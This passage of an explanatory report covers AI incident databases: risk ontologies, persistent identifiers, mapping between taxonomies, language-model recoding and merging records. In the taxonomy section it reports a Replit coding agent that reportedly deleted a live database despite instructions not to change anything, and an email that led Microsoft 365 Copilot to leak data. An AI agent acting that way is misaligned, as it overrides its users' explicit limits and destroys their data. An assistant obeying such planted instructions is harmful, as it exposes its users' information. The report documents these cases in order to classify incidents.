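| Area of impact | Non-discrimination |
| Control | Manual review |
| Severity | No information |

AIRO's relations connect the rows. The biased training is a source of the risk, the risk's consequence is the failed recognition, and the impact of that consequence is unfair dismissal. A program can follow this chain in either direction. If other records use the same terms, it could start from unfair dismissal and find every risk source that led to it.

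The researchers also used the encoding to test whether the system would count as high-risk under the AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2022. They wrote a query that retrieved the relevant facts and compared the results with the Act's list of high-risk uses. Uber's system matched because it identified people from biometric data and helped decide whether they kept their work. The 2026 paper cites only the employment reason.

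This encoding describes a risky system well, but it is a poor record of an incident. It combines several drivers' experiences in one entry, and the published tables don't show how many drivers lost work, or when or where, so nobody could use it to count incidents or match them to records in another database. *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, the ontology's documentation, lists no class for an incident. IBM researchers reused AIRO in their own risk-management software, and IBM's schema does have an incident class, called "RiskIncident".

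Many of the values would also be local to one database. Golpayegani and colleagues' third test case is Proctify, an imaginary system that watches students for cheating during online exams. The encoding uses VAIR's terms for education, students and deep learning. But the researchers made up identifiers for the risk (inaccuracy for people with darker skin) and the control (testing for bias) for this example. If two databases encoded the same problem this way, each would probably invent its own term for the risk, and a search across both would have to match the wording.

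### Who uses these identifiers

The only worked examples are a fictional system called Proctify and two real ones, Uber's system and a Spanish police system called VioGén. Golpayegani and colleagues chose the real ones partly because detailed documents were available, which is unusual for AI incidents. They acknowledge that the set is limited. They encoded the cases by hand and report no test of whether other people would encode them the same way. Neumaier compared existing ontologies with a new one for documenting AI systems and did not credit either AIRO or VAIR with covering data requirements.

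The researchers offer citations as further evidence that the ontologies are useful. They analysed 63 works that cite the first AIRO paper and 58 that cite the first VAIR paper. They give the total as 121, but ten works cite both papers, so there are 111 distinct works.

Of the 63 works citing AIRO, 22 reused the ontology in some way, and 8 of the 58 works citing VAIR reused that vocabulary. Most of the rest cite the papers as background or related work, or borrow their analysis of the AI Act. The uses range from checking compliance to documenting bias, and research groups at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs are among those that built on the work.

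"Reuse" here includes reading the ontology for ideas as well as importing it into software, but only importing gives two projects the same identifiers. One Nokia study, for example, put AIRO's and VAIR's definitions into prompts for language models that analysed AI incidents. That may make the models' answers more consistent, but it doesn't by itself put shared identifiers in the results. Only two works reused AIRO through DPV, and one of them shares a co-author with AIRO.

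Golpayegani and colleagues list no incident database among the works that reuse either ontology. The closest example they list is a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems. Their literature search may have missed a database that publishes records with these identifiers.

In the 2025 position paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, including AIID's Sean McGregor, propose that outside researchers report flaws in general-purpose AI on a standard form that software can read and pass on to everyone affected. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, the paper reuses VAIR to annotate these reports. If a flaw report and a later incident record used the same term, a developer could check whether a known flaw had later caused harm. But this would work only if the incident databases also adopted VAIR's terms.

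The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) lists the criteria for adding a taxonomy to the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database's maintainers want a machine-readable format, unique identifiers for categories and, ideally, a way to map the categories to other major taxonomies. Definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes between coders, and the taxonomy must be available under AIID's Creative Commons licence. They also prefer organisations that intend to maintain their taxonomy and apply it to new incidents.

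The policy doesn't ensure that unique identifiers are also persistent. A taxonomy's editors could number its categories from 1 to 20 and renumber them in the next edition, and the identifiers would still be unique within each edition. The policy also doesn't require version numbers or a rule for retiring categories. AIID could add both requirements with little effort, and doing so would be easier before more taxonomies arrive.

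### When a code list is enough

Building a full ontology takes much more work than publishing a list of terms. Many of the searches that people want to run on incident data don't need one:

| Question | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Which records have the category "psychological harm"? | A code list with persistent identifiers |
| Which records used a category that has since been retired? | The same list, with versions and retirement flags |
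| Which records involve any kind of harm to health? | The same list, with broader and narrower links |
| Which risk had no known safeguard? | An ontology with relations between risks and safeguards |
| Which systems would be high-risk under the AI Act? | An ontology, plus rules that combine several facts |
| Which records contradict themselves, for instance by describing a hazard as having killed someone? | An ontology that states which categories exclude each other |

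The VioGén case shows why the fourth question needs relations. Spanish police use the system to estimate how likely an abuser is to attack a victim again. The 2022 encoding lists two risks. The first is that poor input data make the predictions wrong, and the safeguard is that officers can raise a score by hand. The second is that officers trust the system too much and leave the score alone. The sources contain no safeguard for this risk.

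AIRO links the safeguard to the first risk only, because the second risk is that officers fail to use it. In a simple record with one field for both risks and another for the safeguard, a reader might assume that the safeguard covered both.

A programmer could get the same answers from an ordinary database with linked tables and some custom code. But an ontology's relations and rules are published, so other databases can use them without anyone writing that code again. Not everything called an ontology has such relations. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the Artificial Intelligence Ontology has 444 concepts but no relations between them beyond its hierarchy, so in practice it is a taxonomy.

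AIRO has relations, but software can't use it to detect every contradiction. An automated checker flagged that some of its classes don't formally exclude each other. The researchers kept it that way so that one thing could belong to several classes. They also let some relations take any kind of subject or object, to keep the ontology flexible. Both choices make cases easier to encode, but they also make it harder for software to find mistakes.

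A versioned code list with broader and narrower links is therefore enough for joint search, and it provides the vocabulary needed for pooled counts. An ontology is more useful for studying causes or checking legal compliance. Those tasks depend on facts that news articles often omit, such as the severity in the Uber case, so an ontology suits companies and regulators better than it suits volunteer databases.

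The databases could start with the list and add relations later, as long as the identifiers stayed the same. DPV already offers something similar. W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.0* describes a default edition based on SKOS and a simple web language for classes, and a separate edition in OWL, W3C's language for full ontologies.

### How persistent identifiers fail

A term's address can stop working when the service that hosts it moves, and even well-funded services move. BODC's documentation for an older NERC server gives addresses under a different web domain from today's. That server also put the list's version in every term's address, so the same term could have several addresses. Old datasets that contain these addresses depend on someone to redirect or convert them.

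A redirection service such as w3id lets the public address stay the same when the files move, but someone must update the redirect. The working draft of VAIR is on the GitHub page of one of its editors. If that page disappeared, the permanent address would stop working until someone updated the redirect. The researchers have also put copies of both ontologies in Zenodo, a public research archive. The definitions would survive there, but a program following the original address wouldn't find them.

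A term's definition can change while its identifier stays the same. In late June 2024, version 1.0 of Golpayegani's *AIRO* defined an impact as a "tangible adverse effect" on people, society or the environment. Three weeks later, the page at the same address, still numbered 1.0, defined it as an "outcome" and did not require it to be tangible or adverse. A coder who left out a victim's distress in June because it was intangible might have included it in July, and nobody could tell from the identifier which definition the coder had used.

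Other terms changed in the same three weeks. "AreaOfImpact" became "SphereOfImpact", and by April 2025 the documentation had gone back to "AreaOfImpact". A record made in between would have an identifier missing from both the earlier and later versions.

The researchers made these changes because they were revising AIRO through seven versions of the EU's AI Act, whose final text was published in July 2024. They recorded their edits on GitHub but chose to wait until the ontology was stable before publishing numbered versions. Someone who searches the edit history can probably reconstruct what a term meant on a given day, but software that follows the permanent address gets only the latest definition.

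Small errors in identifiers can also go unnoticed and produce wrong results. In Golpayegani's version 0.2 of AIRO, the address for biometric identification ends in "BiometricIdnetification". The 2022 paper includes a rule that flags a system as high-risk if its purpose is biometric identification, and the rule uses the correct spelling. If a coder copied the misspelt address from the ontology, the rule wouldn't flag the system. The April 2025 documentation prints the address for "automation level" under "human involvement" too, so a coder who copied it from there would record the wrong concept.

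Version 0.2 also used "AIRO" in capitals in its addresses, while later versions use "airo", and software treats these as different identifiers. Changing the letters to lowercase is not enough to convert the old identifiers, because the meaning of "AI user" also changed. It used to mean whoever operates a system under their own authority, and it now means anyone who interacts with the system. For Uber's system, the old definition refers to the company and the new one to its drivers.

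The full marks from FOOPS! don't protect against such changes, because the checker examines a vocabulary only as it is on the day of the test. A better safeguard is to archive every published version and run a program that compares each new one with the last. If a definition has changed under the same identifier, the maintainers should have to explain why or create a new term.

A vocabulary needs a maintainer to answer questions, consider new terms and correct mistakes. Without one, coders who meet a new kind of harm will force it into an old category or invent their own term, and the databases' categories will diverge again. *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, by Golpaygani, Pandit and Lewis, is still labelled an "Unofficial Draft". Its concepts are more likely to be maintained now that they have joined DPV, whose group meets regularly and has published several updates, listed in W3C's *Releases*.

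The move has also left some concepts with more than one permanent identifier, because AIRO and VAIR remain available separately. If one database used AIRO's term for a risk and another used DPV's, both would have followed the FAIR principles, but a program would still need a mapping to treat the terms as equivalent.

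## Translating between competing taxonomies

AI incident databases are unlikely to share one set of categories soon, because each has years of records under its own scheme and switching would mean reclassifying them all. Anyone who wants to count records by category across several databases can either work out how the categories correspond and convert the labels, or ignore the labels and reclassify each event from its description.

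### What each taxonomy classifies

In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The table shows how an annotator might classify this event under the main taxonomies. Only the last row follows a published classification.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | The Replit event |
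|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Tangible harm that has occurred |
| GMF | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure | Writing software; a language model; cause uncertain |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened | The AI system, after deployment; intent debatable |
| MIT domain taxonomy | The area of risk | Failure of an AI system |
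| AIAAIC | Harm | Loss to a business |
| Agent Incident Registry | How an AI agent came to be involved, and what resulted | The agent acted with partial autonomy and caused real harm |

According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), CSET's taxonomy requires four elements for an AI harm: somebody or something that suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Coders then separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

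GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) was designed for AIID, where coders usually have only news articles to work from. An article may show that a face recognition system picked out the wrong person without explaining why. GMF therefore lets coders mark each label as "known" or "potential", which separates established facts from an engineer's informed guesses about the cause.

The two MIT taxonomies come from a study of risks rather than incidents. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes how its researchers collected existing lists of AI risks and organised them by cause and by subject. The collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The causal taxonomy is deliberately simple, and its developers acknowledge that many risks arise from human decisions and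 AI behaviour together. In the Replit case, for example, a person gave the agent access to the database, and the agent deleted it.

AIAAIC's repository has categories for sectors, technologies and purposes, as well as for effects on people and society. Researchers built a separate harm taxonomy from the repository, and it overlaps with much of CSET's.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest and most specialised of these taxonomies, classifying 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents from 2022 to 2026. Coders record whether the agent acted, was the target, produced output that a person acted on, or only gave a response that someone had drawn out of it. They also choose from 12 "attack surfaces", such as coding agents and browser agents, and eight families of trigger, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

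The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In June 2025, researchers showed that a carefully written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry records this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, while the Replit deletion counts as real harm. A taxonomy that sorts incidents only by type of harm might put both under loss of data.

### When different taxonomies prevent a pooled count

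AIID hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues argue that this variety is useful for a single record because each taxonomy can answer a different question. Its value for pooled counts depends on which records have which labels.

Having two taxonomies causes no problems if every record in both databases is classified with both CSET's harm categories and GMF's failure causes. An analyst can then use CSET to count financial losses, GMF to count failures caused by biased data, or both to find out how often biased data led to financial losses.

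One database may classify harms using CSET's categories and the other using AIAAIC's. Converting one set to the other may be enough to combine the counts, depending on how closely the categories match.

If incidents are labeled only by harm in one database and only by cause in the other, one set of labels can't be converted into the other. A label that identifies biased data as the cause of a failure doesn't indicate whether the victim lost money or went to jail. Someone has to read the second database's records and classify the harms.

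AIID has this last problem internally. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that when AIID had just over 750 incidents, coders had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 of them and GMF to 188. Even if every incident with a GMF label also had a CSET label, an analyst could compare causes with harms for only a quarter of the database. CSET's coders wanted to show what such classification could offer and didn't aim to cover every incident, but a user who filters AIID by a CSET category could easily mistake the result for a complete count. In 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues found that these fields were still inconsistently filled.

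### Mapping one category to another

SKOS, the W3C standard for publishing vocabularies, also has five relations for linking categories in different vocabularies. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines what each relation means, and those definitions determine what an analyst can safely do with a count:

| Relation from category A to category B | Meaning | Consequence for counting |
|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | A and B are interchangeable for most purposes | Add A's records to B |
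| closeMatch | A and B are interchangeable in some searches | Search both, but check before adding |
| broadMatch | B is broader than A | Add all of A's records to B |
| narrowMatch | B is narrower than A | Only some of A's records belong in B |
| relatedMatch | A and B have some other connection | Don't add them |

Some labels can be converted in only one direction. AIM's label "Physical (death)" is narrower than CSET's category for harm to physical health or safety, so every death in AIM can count towards CSET's category. Converting in the other direction would record non-fatal injuries, such as broken arms, as deaths.

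Paeth and colleagues planned to harmonise AIID's "issue" with the OECD's "hazard". Hazards also include near misses, so "issue" maps to "hazard" roughly as a broadMatch. If the databases treated the two as exact matches, an analyst converting hazards to issues would record near misses as events that had never happened.

If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software can treat A and C as the same. W3C doesn't allow this chaining for close matches because small differences add up. If each close match is right for 90% of records and the errors are independent, only about 73% of records would be converted correctly at every step of a three-step chain. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives a similar rule for merging, under which a program might be allowed to merge two items linked by an exact match but not two linked by a close match.

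SKOS has no relation for categories that overlap without one containing the other. Someone who maps "online abuse" to "psychological harm" has to choose between a close match and a related match, and neither shows how many records belong in both categories.

### Recording who made a mapping and why

Many mappings are spreadsheets with two columns, one for each vocabulary. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) describes how this causes trouble in biology. Two anatomy vocabularies both have the term "limb", but they differ in which species it covers. A two-column file pairs the terms without recording this difference.

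SSSOM is a format for publishing mappings with the information needed to judge them. It is still a table, so people can edit it in a spreadsheet. Each row must have identifiers for the two terms, the relation between them, and how somebody or some software arrived at the match. Optional columns record the author, the reviewer, the date, the software version and a confidence score. A simplified file for AI incidents might look like this:

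| Subject | Relation | Object | Basis | Author | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM: Physical (death) | broadMatch | CSET: physical health or safety | Human review | Editor A | 1 Dec 2026 |
| AIID: issue | broadMatch | OECD: hazard | Human review | Editor A | 1 Dec 2026 |
| AIID: incident | **not** exactMatch | OECD: incident | Human review | Editor B | 2 Dec 2026 |

The last row records a rejected match. Without it, a later editor might notice that both organisations use the word "incident", assume nobody had considered the pair and add an exact match. Recording rejections also helps users distinguish pairs that don't match from pairs nobody has checked.

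Knowing each mapping's author and basis helps users choose when mappings conflict. If one file lists two categories as an exact match because their names are identical, and another lists them as a close match because an editor compared 50 records, a user has good reason to prefer the second. Software can also leave out automated matches below a chosen confidence score.

Two databases can have matching categories but record their values differently. *Aligning Standards Communities for Omics Biodiversity Data* describes a mapping between Darwin Core and MIxS, a checklist for describing genetic samples. Even closely related terms could differ in meaning or require values in different formats, so the group that made the mapping proposed extra SSSOM columns for format. Incident databases would need something similar for severity, which one might record as a number from 1 to 5 and another as "serious"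 or "not serious".

### IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus

Risk Atlas Nexus, which IBM now calls AI Atlas Nexus, applies this approach to AI risks. It began with IBM's taxonomy, the AI Risk Atlas. In the paper *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) wanted to help companies that had classified their AI systems under one taxonomy and needed to use another.

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes software that includes nine risk taxonomies, among them MIT's and one from NIST. The software stores them in a common structure that builds on AIRO and the Data Privacy Vocabulary, and records mappings between the taxonomies in SSSOM. A user who describes a planned medical chatbot gets a list of likely risks. If the user clicks on "Confabulation", NIST's term for AI output that is confidently wrong, the software shows related risks in other taxonomies, along with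 safeguards and tests.

The Atlas's entry for hallucination shows why the type of relation matters. It lists two related risks: NIST's "Confabulation", which means much the same thing, and "Overreliance", from a list by the software-security nonprofit OWASP, which concerns people trusting AI output too much. A chatbot can hallucinate without anyone believing it, so a database that treated both links as exact matches would wrongly count every hallucination as a case of overreliance.

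OWASP's list used the code LLM09 for "Overreliance" in version 1.1 but uses it for "Misinformation" in the 2025 edition. A mapping to version 1.1 that stored only the code would now point to a different risk, so it needs to store the version too. IBM's taxonomy has also changed. Bagehorn and colleagues describe four top-level categories in 2025, while Golpayegani and colleagues list a fifth for agents in 2026.

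Nexus can suggest mappings automatically, either by comparing numerical representations of the risks' meanings or by asking a language model whether two risks are related. But IBM's user tutorial, *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, describes human verification of the results as "essential". Vejsbjerg and colleagues report over 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but no test of the mappings' accuracy.

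Mapping taxonomies directly to one another takes one mapping per pair, so five taxonomies need ten mappings. If each taxonomy is instead mapped to one common vocabulary, or *hub*, five mappings are enough. The nine taxonomies in Nexus would need 36 direct mappings, or nine with a hub.

A hub saves work but can lose detail. In IBM's tutorial, one sample row links "Violent Crimes" to the Atlas's "Harmful output" as a related match, and another links "Nonviolent Crimes" to the same term with an even weaker "see also". If a second taxonomy also linked its two kinds of crime to "Harmful output", the hub couldn't show which kind in one taxonomy corresponded to which in the other, but a direct mapping could. The tutorial also has a script that proposes mappings from a new taxonomy to nearly all the others, so users of Nexus don't have to rely on a single hub.

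A hub for incident databases would also need separate sections for harms and causes. Mapping CSET's harm categories to GMF's technical causes has little point, so some of the ten pairwise mappings would be almost empty. The most useful mappings would link the harm categories of CSET, AIAAIC and AIM.

### When categories overlap

A careful mapping can still leave a count very uncertain. Suppose a database has 40 records under "online abuse", and an analyst wants to add them to AIM's categories. Some caused psychological harm, some caused reputational harm and some caused both. Records from other databases already include 100 cases of psychological harm and 30 of reputational harm.

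| If the 40 cases caused... | Psychological total | Reputational total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only psychological harm | 140 | 30 |
| Only reputational harm | 100 | 70 |
| Both | 140 | 70 |
| One or the other, in equal numbers | 120 | 50 |

Each total is uncertain by up to 40. For reputational harm, the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 70. The mapping gives no basis for the even split in the last row, and a reader who saw only "120" and "50" would not know that the analyst had guessed.

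Publishing a range is more honest than publishing a single figure. Kumar and colleagues report one for records in which it is debatable whether the agent acted. They coded 380 records as agent actions, and 33% of those involved real harm. Depending on how they classified the debatable records, that share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

Whether the range is good enough depends on the question. Psychological harm is more common than reputational harm in every row, so an analyst who only needs that comparison can use the mapping as it is. If a regulator wants to know whether reputational harm has doubled from 30, someone would need to read the 40 records, which might take an afternoon, because the answer can't be determined from the mapping.

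The Agent Incident Registry combines the two approaches. Kumar and colleagues wrote rules to map its records to OWASP's ten categories of agent risk. The rules use several fields and, where those are insufficient, the record's title and notes. All 451 records within OWASP's scope received at least one category. Kumar and colleagues marked the other 36 as out of scope so that nobody would mistake them for records that still needed a category.

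The result is good for finding cases but awkward for counting them. The 451 records have 964 category labels, so the ten category totals add up to more than twice the number of records. The labels for 175 records come from the rules alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that giving every record a category doesn't prove that the categories are correct.

### Recoding records from their text

Recoding avoids many of these problems because it starts from the event instead of an old label. It also lets a database apply a new category to old records. For example, if AIID added IBM's new category for agents as a field but editors applied it only to new records, incidents involving agents would seem to begin that year. Rereading and recoding the older records would fix this.

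Descriptions of incidents are often incomplete. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped produce false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the faulty parts of the system, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. With car crashes, several reports may involve the same model but lack the technical details needed to distinguish one failure from another.

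Recoding by hand is also slow, as AIID's 214 CSET records suggest. The MIT tracker's language model has classified 1,600. Mengesha and colleagues also use a language model, but they ask it a specific question instead of giving it a taxonomy. They build each question from four parts, which form the acronym SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk, or which systems are involved
- **Opportunity:** what exposes the subject to possible harm
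- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to cover

One of their questions is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles that autonomous vehicles drive on US public roads in a calendar year. The vehicles are the subject, the miles are the opportunity, and the injury or damage is the risk event.

The software gives the model one AIID record at a time. By default, this includes the title, the description and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Users can add up to 4,000 characters from one news report. The model labels the subject match and the risk event match separately as "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and gives short reasons. It also estimates the minimum and maximum amount of harm.

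A record is a full match if both answers are "true". It is a partial match if either answer is "indeterminate". The instructions tell the model to choose "indeterminate" over "false" when in doubt, which leaves more borderline records for people to check. If there are far more partial than full matches, the software warns that the question may be too narrow. If either period has fewer than three full matches, the software does not report a trend.

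### Measuring agreement between coders

A simple way to test coding is to give two people the same records and see how often they agree. Coders can also agree by luck, especially if a category is rare, and *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. The scores in the MIT tracker's trial are kappa values, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents caused psychological harm:

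| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First coder: yes** | 15 | 5 |
| **First coder: no** | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 records, or 0.90 of the total. Each answers "yes" 20% of the time. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both say "yes" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the records and both say "no" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes 0.68 altogether. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

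(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

If each coder says "yes" to only five of the 100 records, and they never choose the same one, they still agree on 90 records, all of them "no". But kappa is about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less than they would by chance. Their coding would be useless for finding cases.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their model with people on two questions, one about autonomous vehicles and one about chatbots. Three people coded the records for the first question and four coded those for the second, without seeing the model's answers. The table gives the average kappa for pairs of people and for pairs of one person and the model.

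| Question | Decision | Two people | Person and model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Autonomous vehicles | Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| | Risk event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| | Risk event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on full matches at least as well as people agreed with each other. It did much worse at identifying the risk event for vehicles. The instruction to prefer "indeterminate" may partly explain this. If a person answers "false" and the model answers "indeterminate", their answers differ on the risk event, but both rule out a full match.

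This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers ran one model once, and each average comes from three to six pairs. One person agreed perfectly with the model about the chatbot matches, which may mean they had seen its answers. If the average of 0.81 includes that pair, the other three average about 0.75, which is still above the human figure. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and current models may well do better.

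The two reviewers in the MIT tracker's trial had an agreement score of only 0.31 on severity. Judging how bad a harm was is probably harder than deciding whether a car injured somebody, though both studies are too small to show how much harder. If it is harder, databases could start pooling counts of well-defined events long before they could pool severity ratings.

For the Agent Incident Registry, a second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels. This can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether two people would choose the same labels independently, because the second person may accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't report a kappa score.

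### How coding errors change the totals

Two coders can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't establish accuracy. With a set of records that have reliable answers, researchers can measure a coder's accuracy in two ways. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the coder finds, and *specificity* is the share of other records that the coder correctly rejects.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 records involve psychological harm, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 true cases and wrongly flags 45 (5%) of the other 900 records. The resulting count of 125 is 25% too high even though the model missed 20 true cases, and more than a third of the flagged records are wrong.

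The same model distorts comparisons between databases. In a second database with only 20 true cases in 1,000 records, it would correctly flag 16 of them and wrongly flag 49 other records, for a total of 65. The first database has five times as many true cases as the second, but the model would count fewer than twice as many.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total by subtracting the false matches that would occur if none of the records were true cases (5% of 1,000, or 50), then dividing the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.75). For the first database, (125 − 50) ÷ 0.75 gives the correct total of 100. For the second, (65 − 50) ÷ 0.75 gives 20. This fixes the totals but doesn't identify which records are wrong.

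The correction works only if the error rates are right for the database being corrected. A model tested on AIID's edited summaries might make different mistakes with AIM's entries or with records in another language, so each database needs its own test. The test also has to include enough records without the harm. Mengesha and colleagues sampled separately from the model's full matches, partial matches and rejections, which ensured some of each but probably made matches more common in the test than in AIID.

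Counts of rare harms are especially sensitive to false matches. The model found 12 full matches for the question about chatbots and self-harm among AIID's 362 incidents for 2025. If the true count were 12, a model with 95% specificity would be expected to add 17 or 18 false matches. At such low numbers, checking every match by hand, as the researchers did, is easier than correcting the total statistically.

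### Do language models make shared vocabularies unnecessary?

Spending years agreeing on categories may seem unnecessary if a model can read any record and answer any question. Work by Mengesha and colleagues lends this objection some support. Neither AIID nor AIM has a category for chatbots that encourage self-harm, yet the researchers could search both for such cases. They estimate that answering one of their questions takes an hour or two. They also interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found that their ways of thinking about incidents varied as much as their jobs, so a fixed list of categories would probably never suit everyone.

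The objection is largely right for joint search, since users can see and discard wrong results. Models also make it practical to recode thousands of old records when a taxonomy changes.

Pooled counts still need a precise definition of what to count. A SORT question provides one, but only for those who use it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help. Few incidents would match it fully, and many would match only in part because they involved adults or attempted suicides. If one agency counted teenagers' deaths and another counted deaths and attempts at any age, adding their totals would make no sense, even if both used the same model.

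The agencies could avoid this by publishing the question with a persistent identifier and a version number, which would give them a shared vocabulary of one term. If they published 50 questions this way, they would also want to record which ones were broader or narrower versions of others.

Existing categories can affect a model's results too. Before looking for self-harm cases in AIM, the researchers kept only entries that AIM had labelled with death, physical injury or psychological harm. They would have missed any relevant case that AIM had labelled only as reputational harm.

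No model can recover facts that are missing from the text. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether any safeguards worked, and the field for the tools that an agent could use is "unknown" in every record. A better model might find details that a person overlooked, but it could only guess at the contents of logs that a company never published.

A published code is also easier to check than an answer a model generates when queried. Mengesha and colleagues' software logs which model it used, and this should be standard. Suppose a database reports 110 cases of psychological harm one year and 140 the next, after switching to a new model. The rise might come from the switch. If the database's maintainers have kept the original text and the exact definition, they can check by running the new model on the first year's records.

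## Removing duplicates and checking the merged counts

Courts in several US states have punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI tool had made up. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) discusses five database records of such incidents. The records describe three events: a New York case and a California case that each appear in both AIID and AIM, and a Utah case from AIM. A shared vocabulary could give all five records the same labels for country, industry and type of failure. All ten possible pairs of records would then match on those labels, although only two pairs describe the same event.

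Records of the same event can also have different labels. In the New York case, the article behind the AIID record describes an upcoming hearing, while the article behind the AIM record reports a $5,000 fine. A coder using these articles would enter a financial penalty only in the AIM record. Matching records therefore requires evidence about the particular event.

### Identifiers that would help

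Four kinds of identifier would make this easier, and all four exist in some form:

| What it identifies | What exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Each database's own record numbers | No number that several databases share |
| AI system and version | Developers' model names; the EU's database of high-risk systems | No universal catalogue, and users often can't see the version |
| Organisation | The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code | Many small firms have no code, and nor do anonymous scammers |
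| Source article | Its web address | One news agency story may appear at dozens of addresses |

A record number is unique only within its own database. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* reports that some US case numbers led to the wrong reports when looked up in VigiBase, because other countries number their cases in a similar way. Using the record's full web address, or adding a prefix for the database, prevents such collisions. Copies of the record also need to keep the number, as E2B requires for drug reports. ETSI's record format has no field for such a number.

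The most precise identifiers for AI systems come from their developers. OpenAI's API, for example, has offered dated versions such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", but people using the ChatGPT website normally see a much less specific name. Once its high-risk rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require providers of many high-risk systems to register a trade name and any other reference that identifies the system unambiguously. Incident reports could then include that reference, although one registry entry may cover a system through several changes of model.

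Organisations are easier to identify. Financial regulators already use the legal entity identifier to distinguish companies with similar names and to record which company owns which. Incident databases could use it to show that one database's "Google" is a subsidiary of another's "Alphabet". Companies have to apply and pay for an identifier, so the databases would still need their own for organisations without one.

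Two records that cite the same article probably describe the same event, and ETSI requires every record to link to supporting material. But one article can cover several incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues give the example of an AIID record about a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely said had killed two of his sons. The article they used for it also reports that Apple suspended a news summary tool in the UK. A program that matched records only by article could merge the two incidents.

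### Central and decentralised numbering

For decades, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly known software flaw an identifier. Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in 2021, is CVE-2021-44228. Security companies, software makers and governments all use that identifier, so they know they mean the same flaw without comparing descriptions.

CVE is centralised. The programme authorises organisations to assign numbers under its common rules and keeps one official list. If two numbers turn out to refer to the same flaw, the programme can reject one. The drawback is that everybody depends on one programme and its funding.

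The newer Global CVE system (GCVE), which ETSI used as the model for its directory, is decentralised. Each participating organisation gets its own number and includes it in every identifier it issues, so it can number flaws without a central body's approval. Existing CVE numbers are included by adding a zero in front, so Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) becomes GCVE-0-2021-44228.

GCVE's method prevents two organisations from issuing the same identifier for different flaws, but they can still issue different identifiers for the same flaw. If AIID and AIM numbered incidents this way, the New York court case would probably get two numbers. Somebody would have to publish a link between the two numbers to show that they refer to the same event.

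Decentralised numbers with published links are probably the better choice for AI incidents. The databases already have their own numbers, and none has authority over the others. A central body would also have to decide whether a fraud with 5,000 victims gets one number or 5,000, and the databases don't agree on this. Each link should record who made it, when and on what evidence, as SSSOM does for links between categories. The original records remain available if an editor later finds that a link is wrong.

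### Probabilistic record linkage

When records have no shared number, software has to compare their other details. In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a method for this called *probabilistic record linkage*. It gives each field two probabilities:

- **m** is the probability that the field agrees if the two records describe the same event.
- **u** is the probability that the field agrees if they describe different events.

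Mistakes and differences in editorial rules reduce m, and common values increase u. For example, many pairs of unrelated incidents agree on the country because both incidents happened in the United States.

Suppose one database has 1,500 records, another has 2,200, and 600 events are in both. Each database lists an event only once. There are 1,500 × 2,200 = 3.3 million possible pairs, of which 600 are true matches. Before we compare any fields, the odds that a pair matches are 600 to 3,299,400, or 1 to 5,499.

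If a field agrees, the odds are multiplied by m ÷ u. These are invented values for four fields:

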